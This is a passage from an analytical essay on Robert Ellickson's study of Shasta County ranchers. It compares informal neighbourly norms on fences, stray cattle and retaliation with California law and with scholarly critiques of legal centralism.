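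Dick Coombs, for instance, decided that the fence he shared with Ed Donaldson needed more than three strands, and persuaded Donaldson to join him in adding a fourth. Two neighbors discussing a planned expense in advance was about as close as the county came to the bargaining in Coase's example, though these two started from the norm. California had a statute on sharing fence costs, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the cattlemen generally didn't know about it and would have ignored it if they had. Neighbors sometimes failed to agree, but this caused little ill feeling.

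Upkeep was even less formal. Wire slackens in summer heat and tightens in winter cold, and a jumping deer can snap the top strand. Fallen trees, bulls and cars also damage fences. A former supervisor who ranched told Ellickson that a man working alone could inspect and repair about two miles of fence a day. Shellworth estimated that he spent a quarter of his working hours on fences, including work on his corrals. Neighbors mended the boundary fence on their own initiative and kept no tally, though a man who did nothing for years could expect complaints.

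*Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a history of trespass by farm animals in Britain's settler colonies and the countries they became, also summarizes the book's findings. It also reports that neighbors never billed each other for repairs, but differs on who paid for new fences. In this version, ranchers and ranchette owners simply split the cost in open range, while in closed range the rancher paid the full cost of a fence that kept his cattle out of a ranchette owner's garden.

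If that were right, the legal status of the land would have affected who paid, which would count against Ellickson's main claim. The account in Astral Codex Ten seems more likely, because it fits his finding that closures did not change how neighbors dealt with trespass. The two versions could also describe the same behavior. The supervisors tended to close areas where ranchettes were spreading, and ranchette owners had few animals or none. If people split costs in proportion to livestock, ranchers would have paid the whole bill more often in closed range, even if nobody had considered the land's legal status.

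### The norm beside the statute

Under section 841 of the California Civil Code, which dated from 1872, neighbors were "mutually bound equally to maintain" the fences between them, unless one chose to leave his land unfenced. If he later enclosed it, he had to refund his neighbor a fair share of what the fence was then worth. The rule was the same in open and closed range.

The legislature rewrote the section in the Good Neighbor Fence Act of 2013. Equal shares are still the default for adjoining owners, but either owner can try to rebut that presumption in court. According to Hansen, a lawyer who writes about California land law, the legislature recognized that some fences do little or nothing for one neighbor, who shouldn't have to subsidize the other. Under the new section, which a surveyors' forum reproduced as *New Fence Law 2014*, a judge who finds the presumption rebutted can order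 a smaller contribution or none.

Three hypothetical cases show where the norm and the two versions of the statute differ. In each case, materials are priced at 1982 levels and the neighbors do the work themselves.

| Fence | By the norm | Section 841 in 1982 | Section 841 as amended in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ranchers replace a mile of worn-out fence ($2,000), with 60 cattle on one side and 20 on the other | $1,500 and $500 | $1,000 each | $1,000 each, unless the smaller rancher rebuts the presumption |
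| A rancher fences a quarter mile along a ranchette with no livestock ($500) | Rancher pays $500 | Rancher pays $500, but the ranchette owner owes a share if he later encloses his land | $250 each, unless the ranchette owner rebuts the presumption |
| A rancher fences a mile along a timber company's forest ($2,000) | Rancher pays all or nearly all | Rancher pays $2,000 while the forest stays unfenced | $1,000 each, unless the company rebuts the presumption |

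The old statute would divide the cost of the two ranchers' fence differently from the norm whenever their herds differ in size. The rancher with the larger herd would save $500 by insisting on his legal rights. But he would have to learn the law, press the claim, and then keep sharing a fence, and probably water, with a neighbor who knew he had done it.

Under the norm, the ranchette owner in the second case pays nothing because he has no animals to keep in. If he kept two horses and the rancher kept forty cattle, his share of the $500 would be about $24, and a rancher who feeds other people's strays for months would probably not ask for it. Under the old statute, he would also pay nothing until he fenced his other three sides, when the rancher could demand a contribution. Either way, he avoids paying only if the rancher is willing to build the fence. Near Oak Run, at least eight ranchette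 owners paid for fences just to keep Ellis's cattle out, although under the norm Ellis should have paid.

Forest owners had even less reason to contribute. Ellickson learned of no timber company, federal agency or grazing tenant that had fenced the edge of a forest, while ranchers in the grasslands and foothills almost always had fences around their land. So where a ranch met the forest, the rancher had presumably paid for the fence. This fits the norm and the old statute equally well, so it is weak evidence that people were following one rather than the other.

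Leasing the forest to a traditionalist for the summer would barely change the shares. A square mile of forest feeds about two cows with their calves, while a square mile of unirrigated ranch pasture supports 32 to 64 through the winter and spring. If the $2,000 were split in proportion to those numbers, the traditionalist would owe about $60 to $120. Yet his untended cattle were the most likely to wander down and eat someone's hay. Counting the animals near a fence works well between two ranchers whose herds stay put, but it is a poor measure of the trouble a few mountain cattle can cause.

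The 2013 amendment brought the statute closer to the norm, since a neighbor who gains little from a fence can now ask to pay less than half. But the ranchers' rough split depended on livestock, while a judge could also consider that a ranchette owner without animals may value a fence because it marks his boundary and keeps hunters out. The amended section also defines a landowner as a private person or entity, which seems to exclude the Forest Service. If so, a rancher whose pasture borders a national forest would have no claim under the section for any part of the fence.

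## How ranchers and neighbors disciplined those who broke the norms

When a neighbor let the mental account run too far out of balance, residents thought the right response was to "get even", which meant doing enough to restore the balance and no more. They usually did this through self-help, which is enforcement by the injured party without court or police. Ellickson ranks self-help as the lowest level of sanction, followed by complaints to county officials, claims for money made without a lawyer, and lawsuits. Shooting a neighbor's steer counts as self-help, so it ranks below telephoning the animal control officer.

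### Gossip, threats and dead cattle

Gossip was the mildest form of self-help. One longtime resident, who had also lived for years in a California suburb, said people around Oak Run gossiped "all the time", much more than in the suburb. Another told Ellickson that he had deliberately spread word that a traditionalist had been "impolite" when collecting his cattle, and that the man apologized. Families who had ranched there for generations and meant to stay were especially careful, because gossip about a stray they were slow to collect could permanently damage the family's reputation.

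Gossip works only if it reaches people whose opinion the offender values, so the size of the community matters. Ellickson did not know how many people lived in the area he studied. Astral Codex Ten's guess is 300 to 1,000 people in 100 to 300 families, which seems small enough for gossip to spread. Yngvesson thinks gossip may reveal more about people's local standing than about what made them control their cattle. The traditionalist's apology is the only case Ellickson gives of gossip changing what someone did, and apologizing is much easier than building a fence.

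If gossip failed, a victim might drive the cattle somewhere very inconvenient for their owner. Two landowners admitted to doing this. California law lets a landowner use reasonable force to drive strays off his land, but it is unclear how far he may take them. Ellickson cites an 1836 New Hampshire decision that held a man liable for eight sheep that died after he drove them three miles. In 1890 a Texas court found no crime in driving cattle three or four miles, but in that case the cattle's owner had meant them to trespass.

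Six landowners readily volunteered that they had threatened to kill a neighbor's animal if it came back. Ellickson thought them no less civilized than the others. People who had suffered repeated trespasses felt justified in killing the animal once they had given a warning. Ellickson learned the identities of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, and another landowner told him about running an uncooperative neighbor's steer into a fence.

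One rancher said that, many years earlier, he had kept finding the same bull on his land. He told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate it. The official answered that he "would have deaf ears" if that happened, and the rancher said he went ahead. The retaliation closely fit the offense, because the owner got back a live steer that no longer had a reason to chase other people's cows.

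Killing an animal is harder to reconcile with the rule that retaliation should be proportionate. A yearling was worth more than three years' rent on fenced pasture for a cow and her calf, so anyone who shot one was retaliating for more than lost grass. Either he was also responding to the broken fences, the danger and the owner's disregard, or he was no longer trying to get even and wanted to frighten the owner into keeping his cattle home.

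Killing stray livestock is a crime. A Mendocino County fruit grower who shot livestock in his unfenced orchard without first warning their owner was convicted of maliciously maiming animals, even though the range there was closed. Astral Codex Ten writes that people in Shasta County wouldn't get into trouble for killing a stray. The official's case supports that claim, but it is a single example from long before the study.

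Ellickson found it difficult to estimate how often residents used violence, but he was sure that fear of it was a major reason for order in the county. His best evidence comes from ranchers who ran cattle at large, who freely admitted that they feared it. One traditionalist said he responded to ranchette owners' complaints because he thought they might otherwise poison or shoot his stock. A judge in a rural district remarked that a vicious animal was likely to "disappear" if its owner didn't control it. *Forceful Self-Help and Private Voice* (2018) argues, against the sociologist Max Weber, that no state can in practice monopolize the legitimate use of force.

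### Calling the county

Longtime ranchers prided themselves on solving their own problems, and they went to officials only about rustlers. Most of the people who called the animal control officer or the brand inspector about strays were ranchette owners with little rural experience. In about half the cases, the caller already knew whose animal it was. Ellickson infers that these callers expected the owner to respond faster to someone in authority. Brigham suggests that newcomers may have brought the habit from places where people more often take disputes to officials.

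The official would telephone the owner, who then usually fetched the animal. Officials threatened repeat offenders. In closed range, they might mention impounding the cattle or prosecuting the owner, but Ellickson thought they were bluffing. From 1980 to 1982, the animal control office impounded only one head of cattle, which it had found within a block of its shelter. The district attorney from 1965 to 1979 couldn't recall any prosecutions for cattle trespass on private land.

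In open range, officials warned that the Board of Supervisors might face irresistible pressure to close the area. Cattlemen took this seriously, mostly because they believed a closure would increase their liability for highway accidents. When complaints piled up, Norman Wagoner, a rancher who had served as a supervisor, used to call the area's ranchers together and advise them to put pressure on the offender or risk losing the open range. This gave even ranchers who had never lost any grass to the offender a reason to discipline him.

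### The norm against suing

Ranchers disapproved of asking a neighbor for money and disapproved even more of hiring a lawyer to do it. Wagoner told Ellickson that "being good neighbors means no lawsuits." Owen Shellworth said litigation always left hard feelings. Another landowner, Ann Kershaw, thought only the lawyer made money from lawsuits.

In most years, nobody filed a private suit in the county's courts over trespassing livestock or the cost of boarding strays. The two companies most likely to insure against such losses received fewer than ten trespass claims a year from the whole county, judging by what their adjusters told Ellickson. In a typical claim, a ranchette owner's horse had escaped and trampled a homeowner's shrubs. Homeowners and ranchette owners also brought two or three successful claims a year against ranchers. But the adjuster for the company that insured most of the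 county's ranchers could not remember a single claim by a rancher for trespass damage in twenty years.

The figure for lawsuits depends partly on the memories of court clerks. A clerk who had worked at the Central Valley Justice Court for eleven years could not remember any small claim over animal trespass, although a ranchette owner named Doug Heinz had filed one there in January 1981. The clerks may have forgotten others. But Ellickson also read the complaints from recent periods and found no such claims, so a few forgotten cases would not change the overall finding much.

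Yngvesson suggests that the court dockets may have been empty because people had little choice but to absorb their losses. Court staff elsewhere often treat quarrels between neighbors as "garbage" cases to be dismissed or sent to mediation, and a civil suit costs more than a poor ranchette owner could sensibly spend on a small loss.

Insurance claims help show whether ranchers avoided money claims because of the expense or out of neighborliness. Claiming against a neighbor's policy costs little and doesn't require a judge, so if expense were the only obstacle, ranchers should have done it now and then, but they seem never to have done so. Ranchette owners did make insurance claims but almost never sued, as one would expect if Yngvesson were right about them. The norm against money claims therefore seems to have applied mainly among ranchers.

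One of Ellickson's examples of restraint is weaker than he suggests. John Woodbury, an alfalfa farmer at Round Mountain, made dozens of telephone calls to his county supervisor but never asked the traditionalists for compensation. Until December 1973 his unfenced field lay in open range, so he probably had no legal claim to compensation for most of those trespasses.

### Frank Ellis and Doug Heinz

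Frank Ellis was the hardest test of these sanctions. He was a rancher and real estate broker who came to the county in about 1973, at age 58, and bought a 2,500-acre ranch two miles west of Oak Run. In 1978 he also took over management of the area's biggest ranching estate, whose owners lived elsewhere, which gave him another twenty square miles. He bought hundreds of cattle on credit. By 1981 his hired hands were running two to three thousand head at large in country where almost every other rancher used fences.

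One rancher's holdings did not connect, so his men drove the herds across other people's unfenced land and let them graze there. Much of this land belonged to speculators, who if anything were glad to have the brush eaten back. Ranchette owners near Oak Run did not want his cattle there, and some fenced their land to keep them out. A square twenty-acre ranchette needs about seven-tenths of a mile of fence, or some $1,400 in materials at 1982 prices.

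People who dealt with Ellis described him as charming but spiteful, and said he didn't always keep his word. Gossip among the ranchette owners didn't change his behavior, because he didn't care what they thought of him. They guessed that he would care about his standing with other big ranchers, so they reported him to the directors of the county Cattlemen's Association, but he didn't care what the cattlemen thought either.

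According to one resident, some people around Oak Run responded by rustling Ellis's cattle. The resident suggested that Ellis wear a T-shirt reading "Eat Ellis Beef. Everyone in Oak Run Does!" Ellickson gives no figures for the thefts, and nothing in his account suggests that they made Ellis more careful. Ellis had more than two thousand head, so losing ten would have reduced his herd by less than half a percent.

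In 1978, Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California, moved with his wife and small children to a twenty-acre ranchette about a mile from Ellis's ranch. He kept a few horses and cows behind a five-strand barbed wire fence. By his account, he and Ellis were polite to each other at first. Ellis's cattle got through or over the fence three or four times in 1979, and each time Heinz telephoned, as a good neighbor should. Ellis sent men who chased the cows around the field until they were tired enough to coax back through the fence. This damaged the fence further, and the men never repaired it.

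One snowy day, Heinz found that Ellis's ranch hands had dropped hay for 200 cattle in the narrow plowed driveway leading to his house. Some of the cows had just calved and were jumpy, and they frightened Heinz's children. Heinz bought a shotgun and called the sheriff. Ellis later told acquaintances that Heinz had also begun to talk about "dead cattle."

The next time Ellis's cattle broke in, Heinz seized three of them and kept them for three months without telling him. Feeding a neighbor's strays that long was ordinary in Shasta County, but hiding them or charging for the pasture was not. When Ellis found out and asked for the cattle back, Heinz demanded payment for the pasture. Ellis replied, "You know I'm good for it," and Heinz released the cattle and sent a bill. Ellis refused to pay, and called Heinz "boy" whenever Heinz raised the matter.

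On January 8, 1981, Heinz filed a small claim for $750 to cover property damage, feed and boarding. Eight days later, Ellis's attorney filed a separate suit demanding $1,500 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages for two cows that Ellis said Heinz had shot on federal land. Ellis also wanted to be paid for the weight his three animals had lost in Heinz's care. Heinz called the shooting charge "100 percent lies" and hired a lawyer, who threatened to sue Ellis for malicious prosecution.

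Heinz and Ellis settled in December. Heinz received $300 in damages and $100 toward his attorney's fees. Three months' grazing for three cows would have cost about $90 at the rent for fenced pasture, so the damages also included something for his fence and hay. Ellis's insurance company paid the whole $400, so neither the lawsuit nor his neighbors' opinion had made Ellis himself pay for what his cattle did.

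### The petition to close Oak Run

Heinz had meanwhile turned to politics. He expected plenty of allies, because Ellis's herds held up traffic on the foothill roads for as long as an hour and vehicles had hit Ellis's animals on the Oak Run Road about half a dozen times. In the spring of 1981, after many complaints, Supervisor John Caton told Ellis that he would support closing the range unless Ellis fenced a dangerous three-mile stretch of the road. Ellis promised to build the fence but had not done so by the end of the summer.

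Some of Heinz's allies wanted more mediation, such as having the Cattlemen's Association ask Ellis to manage his herds better. But that fall, without consulting several of them, Heinz drew up a petition to close 96 square miles, enough to include everything Ellis ran. Its stated complaint was the "inconsideration and abuse of the open range law of one rancher," and it received 42 signatures.

Caton did not want another closure on his record after Round Mountain. He publicized the petition at once and showed it to Wayne Thompson, a sheep rancher on the Oak Run Road, who organized a counterpetition and collected 146 signatures. Thompson's neighbor Larry Brennan, the horse breeder, wrote the text even though Ellis's cattle had eaten his hay. The Cattlemen's Association sent in another 24 signatures.

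Caton also reminded Ellis that his own position would depend largely on the fence. Ellis grudgingly had his men put up three miles of five-strand barbed wire, which may have cost him as much as $10,000. He had ignored gossip, the cattlemen and probably theft, but he responded to an elected official who could change the law. The fence protected motorists but not Heinz, whose land lay between it and Ellis's ranch.

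At the supervisors' hearing on February 2, 1982, six people spoke for the closure and thirteen against it. One of Heinz's allies said he knew they would lose when he saw "all those cowboy hats" in the room. Ellis stayed away. Caton recommended leaving the range open, but said that if the trouble continued, the Board should consider closing just the four square miles where most of the complaining ranchette owners lived. The Board rejected the petition unanimously.

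The Board's chairman then asked Bob Bosworth, president of the Cattlemen's Association, to meet with Ellis, Heinz and county officials. The meeting never took place. The cattlemen were willing to use only informal pressure, and Bosworth had already told the Board that this wouldn't work on Ellis, who hadn't been in the county "all that long".

By then, Ellis was already going broke because he had bet on rising beef prices and they had fallen. His banks had begun repossessing his cattle a week or two before the hearing. Heinz moved to a new house in Redding a few days after it, and Ellis left for a farm 100 miles to the south in May. Before going, he ordered his men to tear down the three miles of fence. Brigham notes that the disputes Ellis had caused ended when he left. His creditors had removed the worst offender in the foothills because of his debts, not his cattle's behavior.

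### Hailey, McCall and the "odd ducks"

Ellickson learned of only one other local dispute in which a trespass victim had turned to an attorney. Tom Hailey's family had owned a large tract of foothill forest near Oak Run for three generations. In about 1978, he found cattle there belonging to Curtis McCall, who lived a mile away, and suspected that McCall had let them in through a gate. McCall acted as if they had wandered in by accident. Hailey later found a salt block on the land, of the kind ranchers put out for their herds, and concluded that McCall had lied. He seized the block and saw a lawyer, who advised him to ask for compensation. The two men agreed on a small payment, and Hailey never sued.

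Before hiring lawyers, Hailey had asked McCall to make amends and Heinz had asked Ellis. Each believed that the man he asked had been dishonest. The law also supported their claims, even in open range, because McCall's trespass was apparently intentional and Ellis's cattle had broken through what seems to have been a lawful fence. Both Hailey and Heinz got some money, but other residents still described all four men as "bad apples", "odd ducks" or people who did not understand the natural working order.

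| | Arrival in the county | Ties to the neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis | About 1973 | Ran his ranch with hired hands and ignored his reputation; left in May 1982 |
| Heinz | 1978 | Had few roots and a short temper; began planning his house in Redding in 1980 |
| Hailey | Family there for three generations | Spent much of his time elsewhere; had a name as an eccentric recluse |
| McCall | Late 1970s | Retired engineer; the Haileys called him a "Texan", meaning an unneighborly outsider |

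Three of the four were newcomers, but Hailey's family had been there longer than most. Like the others, he was little affected by local gossip, in his case because he was so often away. Ellickson also points out that people who will soon stop dealing with each other have less reason to settle quietly. This fits Heinz, who was already planning his move when he sued. It doesn't explain Ellis's behavior in 1979, when he was expanding and appeared to be staying. A likelier reason is that he got his labor from hired hands, his money from banks and much of his land from absentee owners, so his neighbors could withhold little from him.

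Four men are too small a sample to support much generalization, and neighbors may have called them odd ducks partly because they had gone to lawyers. Yngvesson thinks the label also hides what the feud was about. She argues that Heinz and Ellis were fighting over the "natural working order" itself, at a time when ranchette owners and modernists were challenging the old cattlemen's place in the county. The petition partly supports her, because Heinz wanted to change the rules for 96 square miles and had the support of at least one old ranching family. But Brennan and the cattlemen wanted to keep the open range without defending Ellis, so at least some residents treated his conduct and the range law as separate questions.

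### The costs and risks of getting even

A person who gets even decides for himself what happened and how to punish it, and he can be wrong. Nobody established whether Heinz had shot Ellis's two cows, or whether anyone had. Where people openly threaten to kill cattle, a rancher who finds a dead cow has several suspects and perhaps no proof, and if he retaliates against the wrong neighbor, he starts a second quarrel.

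Retaliation can also be profitable. Ellickson quotes a historian's account of farmers in nineteenth-century Wyoming who preferred not to fence their land so that they could shoot a winter's supply of beef when cattle wandered in. The people said to be eating Ellis's cattle may have been punishing him, but they were also getting free meat, and an outsider would have trouble telling those motives apart.

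A ranchette owner's security depended partly on whether ranchers thought he might shoot, so victims who were unwilling to threaten anyone had less protection. Most of Heinz's neighbors put up with Ellis's herds or paid to fence them out.

The greatest danger was that cattle owners would answer force with force. Ellickson recounts that large cattle companies in Johnson County, Wyoming, sent in a private army to stop small ranchers from attacking their herds. None of the stories he collected in Shasta County ends with one neighbor injuring another. But Heinz had bought his shotgun after cattle frightened his children in their driveway, and he and Ellis lived only a mile apart.

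## Where the law still mattered

Shasta County cattlemen sued truckers, filled a hearing room to keep the range open, and turned to officials when somebody stole their animals. Despite its title, *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of Ellickson's 1991 book in the magazine Reason, calls law irrelevant only to many of the issues that people expect it to settle, which fairly describes what happened when a cow got into a neighbor's pasture. Some readers, including the economist Caplan (1992), went further and concluded from Ellickson's work that "law is unnecessary for order".

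### When a car hits a cow

Ellickson left collisions between cars and cattle out of his 1986 article but gave them a chapter in his 1991 book. A trucker, or a tourist on the way to Lassen National Park, shares no fence or water supply with the rancher whose cow he hits. He won't hear what people at the Oak Run store think of him, and neither man will have a chance to make it up to the other later. The loss may also be far too large to absorb. Astral Codex Ten mentions a couple with too little liability insurance who lost $100,000 after a motorist hit three cattle in open range, a sum equal to the value of about 267 yearlings at the 1982 auction price.

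According to Astral Codex Ten, whether a collision between a car and cattle happened in open or closed range made no difference to who paid, or at most a slight and mostly theoretical one. Ranchers believed otherwise. They said that in open range "the motorist buys the cow", because the driver should have been more careful, and that in closed range the rancher had to compensate the driver, because he should have fenced his animals in. Loring (1984) told readers of a California highway patrolmen's magazine, in *Motorists vs. Livestock. Who's to Blame in Case of a Collision?*, that a motorist may have to show that the owner was negligent in letting his livestock stray.

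| What happens | What ranchers believed | California law |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a cow in open range | The driver pays for the cow | The owner is liable if the driver can show negligence |
| A car hits a cow in closed range | The owner pays the driver | The same |
| A cow strays onto unfenced crops in open range | The owner owes nothing | The owner owes nothing unless he meant it to happen |
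| A cow strays onto unfenced crops in closed range | The owner pays | The owner pays, even without negligence |

The ranchers had the trespass rules roughly right but ignored them. They did care about the legal difference between open and closed range when cattle were hit on the roads, though it hardly affected liability for those collisions. When collision cases reached lawyers, the ranchers settled or lost, and then complained that lawyers did not understand the law.

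Other cattle states have something like the ranchers' version of the law. Allen Matkins' *Home On The Range* (2018) quotes a Nevada statute that frees the owner of an animal on open range from any duty to keep it off the highway and from liability if a vehicle hits it there. A 2016 decision gave a Nevada owner a complete defense after a motorist died. In Oregon, a mother and daughter sued a ranch for $95,000 after at least three cattle broke through a fence onto an interstate. The La Grande Observer's *Cows on the freeway?* reports that they lost in the trial court and on appeal because that stretch of freeway is open range. Both decisions came long after 1982, so they can't explain where Shasta County's ranchers got the idea, but they make it easier to believe that the ranchers were honestly mistaken.

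Some ranchers acted on the belief in court. Bob Moquet, the traditionalist who ignored his neighbors' complaints at Round Mountain, joined his brother in filing many small claims against motorists who had killed their cattle. Yngvesson reports that Ellickson considered Moquet a deviant but thought these suits were not entirely out of place, because the Moquets were suing truckers, "strangers from another subculture". Ellickson quotes the legal scholar Marc Galanter, who had observed that Americans mostly sue strangers, as in the typical automobile case, or people they have already broken with.

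Prosecutors, too, seem to have left cattle trespass on private land alone, but in 1982 they brought a misdemeanor case after 26 telephone calls about cattle on the roads.

### Why ranchers fought closures

More than 200 people signed petitions during the fight over Oak Run, although hardly any of them would have checked whether the range was open or closed before settling a trespass dispute. Concern about liability for road accidents explains much of this. A rancher who thinks a closure will make him pay for every collision between his cattle and a car has good reason to oppose it, even if he worries little about a neighbor's hay.

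The petitions also reflect concern about traffic and liability. Doug Heinz's list of reasons for closing the range began with cattle on the roads and the danger to school children. The counterpetition began with "Limits of liability", then praised grazing for keeping down the grass that feeds fires, controlling predators and preventing erosion. Earlier closures had also followed traffic. The supervisors approved sixteen between 1946 and 1972, mostly on the edge of Redding. The only one that included much countryside east of the Sacramento River was a strip along State Highway 44, three miles wide and twelve and a half miles long, where mountain cattle had begun to appear in numbers. Its shape suggests that it was not drawn to protect crops.

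Cattlemen also said that a closure would raise their insurance premiums. Astral Codex Ten reports that insurers did not vary rates at that level of detail, and one major company charged the same in Shasta County as in the rest of California. A rancher who wanted extra coverage after a closure could have bought it for about $10 a year. That cost seems too small to explain why people filled a hearing room, even if some of them did not know the price.

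Ellickson argued that the cattlemen were defending their social standing. They believed the county looked up to them, and newcomers from the cities threatened that position. Open range gave cattlemen rights that other landowners lacked. Even if they never used those rights, having them was a sign of special legal status, which a closure would publicly take away. Ranchers would have sounded insecure if they admitted to caring about this, so they argued about liability and insurance premiums instead, and came to believe their own argument. This mistaken belief survived because it cost too little to drive anyone out of ranching, and nobody else gained much by correcting it.

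The theory is plausible but hard to test. Astral Codex Ten offers a simpler possible explanation: collisions were uncommon, most cases settled without a ruling, and ranchers could reasonably suppose that the lawyers were wrong. The modernists' behavior gives Ellickson's theory some support. They opposed closures along with everyone else but did nothing differently once a closure passed. Someone who truly expected new liability might at least have called his insurance agent, though many modernists may already have had enough coverage. The couple who lost $100,000 would be a better test. The loss should have corrected a simple mistake about the law, but a belief that protected their pride might have survived it. Astral Codex Ten asks whether they still thought that the motorist buys the cow, and whether any of their neighbors bought more insurance.

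Yngvesson puts status at the center of the study, and her best evidence is the closure fights, which she reads as a struggle over whether traditionalist cattlemen were still "king" in one of the last open-range parts of California. Ellickson himself described the stakes as who had "what place in the sun". He also thought the Moquets' small claims had symbolic value for the traditionalists, who could learn from them how a new judge regarded their way of ranching and perhaps influence him.

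She is less convincing when she argues that the traditionalists kept their place partly by standing at the top of a moral order that prized neighborliness. Ellickson found them less careful about their neighbors' land than the modernists were, and Moquet was notorious for such carelessness. If good neighbors ranked highest in the foothills, the most respected people would have been families like the Mortons and the Shellworths, who collected their strays promptly and apologized.

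### How a closure changed the use of the forest

Traditionalists gave up grazing leases in areas that the supervisors closed. According to Ellickson, they feared liability to motorists if they ran cattle at large there. Closures therefore reduced the number of loose cattle but did not change how neighbors treated strays.

A rough calculation gives the scale of the decision. Suppose a traditionalist with 100 cows and their calves stops leasing forest and rents fenced pasture for the five months from mid-May to mid-October:

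| | Rent per cow and calf, per month | Cost for the summer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfenced land | $3 | $1,500 |
| Fenced pasture | $10 | $5,000 |

Part of the extra $3,500 paid for keeping his cattle safer behind a fence. But if he moved them only because of the closure, he was mostly paying to avoid a change in collision law that had not happened. The closure did make him liable for crops his cattle ate, but his neighbors almost never claimed for crops.

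These ranchers were also under financial pressure. A yearling that sold for $375 in 1982 would have brought $500 in 1979, and traditionalists already tended to be in the weaker financial position. Low beef prices might have ended some of the leases near Round Mountain even without a closure.

Even so, Ellickson's claim that a change in trespass law doesn't affect how people use resources is too broad. It holds for the fences between ranches and farms and for the handling of strays, but not for summer grazing in the forest. Coase's reasoning about what happens when bargaining is impractical covers that case well. A rancher can talk to the farmer next door, but he can't strike a deal with every driver who might come down Highway 299, so his belief about who must pay for a collision affects where he puts his cattle. Coase assumed that people knew the rule, but here they changed their use of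 the land in response to a mistaken idea of it.

The officials' threats to close the range relied on the same mistake. If an official had explained the law of collisions correctly, his warning would have been less frightening. The foothills' informal order thus got some of its force from a mistaken understanding of the law.

### The case against legal centralism

Ellickson argued mainly against legal centralism, the view that the state is the chief source of rules and their enforcement. He traced this view to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who held that people need a sovereign to keep them from fighting. Ellickson objected that Hobbes apparently thought people could not create even a little order by enforcing norms among themselves.

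Economists who wrote about law had inherited the assumption. A 1993 review essay, *Among the Tribes of Shasta County*, lists the scholars whom Ellickson accused of it. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed had named the state as the only source of the rights people trade, and later writers assumed that everyone knows the law completely. Ellickson also included Coase, whose rancher and farmer bargain without an official's help but start from rights the state has given them. According to Ellickson, even when Coase allowed for transaction costs, he did not consider that neighbors might get their starting rights from norms.

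Shasta County's residents held a rancher in open range responsible for damage he did not legally have to pay for. Ellickson added evidence from elsewhere, which Astral Codex Ten summarizes. After Norway set labor standards for domestic servants in 1948, employers violated them in almost 90 percent of the households that researchers studied, and nobody sued under the act for two years. In California, most therapists thought the *Tarasoff* court decision had given them stronger duties than it had. The ranchers who said that motorists bought the cows they hit similarly misunderstood the law.

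He was equally critical of scholars who thought that law accomplishes nothing. He cited findings that the assignment of property rights in tidal land affects how productive oyster workers are, that the design of workers' compensation affects how often people die at work, and that malpractice law affects how claims settle. He also cited the effect of range closures in Shasta County. Readers who thought he advocated order without any law had missed this part of his argument.

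Ellickson limited his claim about norms to people with continuing ties and to their workaday affairs, meaning ordinary dealings that take the ground rules of life and property as given. Strangers have fewer ways to reward or punish each other, so he expected law to matter more among them. Collision claims fit that expectation. They also come closest to the centralist view, because their outcome depended on a state rule and on the lawyers and insurers who applied it, though the ranchers themselves misunderstood the rule.

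### What the norms took from the state

A rancher who thinks it wrong to take free grazing from a neighbor has to know where the neighbor's land begins, and much of the ownership pattern near Redding went back to a federal grant. As a reward for laying track to Redding, the United States had given the Southern Pacific Railroad alternate square-mile sections of land for twenty miles on both sides of the line. In the 1920s the railroad sold most of its grassland sections for between $2.50 and $5 an acre. The pioneer ranching families bought them, joined up their scattered holdings, fenced them, and stopped running their herds at large. Their habit of keeping cattle at home therefore came partly from this change in ownership and partly from good manners.

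Traditionalists depended on legal documents just as much. Federal agencies owned 42 percent of the county and leased forest to ranchers for terms of up to ten years. Grazing leases set the dates when cattle could enter and had to leave, because cattle that come too early can kill young grass. The agent for many of the timber owners also put a clause in his standard lease that made the rancher cover any liability the owner might incur, although neighbors hardly ever sued over strays.

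Brigham bases his criticism on facts like these. Ellickson mentions that lease boundaries often follow ridges and gulches, and Brigham answers that a ridge becomes a boundary because someone wrote it into a lease. The county is also a legal creation, with a board that decides who is liable for strays. Brigham compares property to marriage, where law is easy to overlook until the couple divorce. On this view, the residents had order, and possibly law, without lawyers, but their order always involved law.

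The handling of strays shows what he means. A rancher who finds another man's cow in his herd and feeds her until the fall does almost everything a cattle thief does, except that he tells the owner, and the brand proves whose she is. The state's brand inspector and a livestock specialist among the sheriff's detectives enforced the ownership that brands established, and even ranchers who avoided officials reported rustlers. An owner could leave a cow with a neighbor for months without much worry because both men took it for granted that she still belonged to the owner.

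Heinz violated both the local norm and state law when he seized three of Ellis's cattle and stayed silent. The norm required him to call the owner, and the Estray Act, California's law on stray livestock, required him to notify the state promptly. Ellickson notes that Heinz's silence technically endangered his own claim under the act. Both requirements made it possible to distinguish someone holding a stray for its owner from someone trying to keep it.

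The law against rustling apparently did not protect Ellis's cattle from his neighbors, but debt law was more effective when used against him.

It is harder to say whether the norms would have survived without the state. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* cites the sociologist Allan Horwitz, who found that vengeful self-help spreads where people lack a legitimate state authority, as in peasant areas of southern Italy with no neutral third party to resolve disputes. Victims in Shasta County threatened cattle, and perhaps they went no further because harming the owner would have brought the sheriff. Ellickson did not think that ground rules must come from government. As Yngvesson summarizes him, people are born with brains, muscles and an instinct to protect themselves and their kin, so they can secure basic rights by threatening to retaliate. His fieldwork can't settle the question because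 the deeds, the courts and the sheriff were present throughout.

### What it meant to be a neighbor

*Among the Tribes of Shasta County* also questions Ellickson's view that neighbors refuse to pay each other in order to save trouble. Suppose one man repairs a shared fence and the other would rather help with a later job than pay him wages. The effort of working out a fair wage would not explain this well, because most ranchers had presumably hired day labor and knew the going rate, or could easily find it out. The essay suggests that the reluctance to pay came from what people thought it meant to be a neighbor.

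It illustrates this with restaurant bills. Many American diners can work out a 15 percent tip almost without thinking, by taking 10 percent and adding half as much again. Yet friends at the same table often split the bill evenly or let one person pay, even when it would be simple to charge each for what he ate. The difficulty of the arithmetic can't explain why they calculate what they owe the waiter but not what they owe each other.

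The example fits Kevin O'Hara's neighbor, who resisted taking money for his corn although its value was presumably easy to work out. Saving trouble may still have mattered. A custom can begin because it spares people arguments and last because they come to see it as decent behavior. Two ranchers who trade work instead of wages avoid arguments and also feel they are treating each other decently.

Yngvesson argues more broadly that no one can separate neighborliness from law. In her view, people learned from open-range law which losses to complain about. Its narrow definition of trespass encouraged residents to regard eaten grass as part of country life, and officials passed this view on. When a ranchette owner in open range complained about mountain cattle, the animal control officer, Brad Bogue, would explain the cattleman's rights before telephoning the cattleman.

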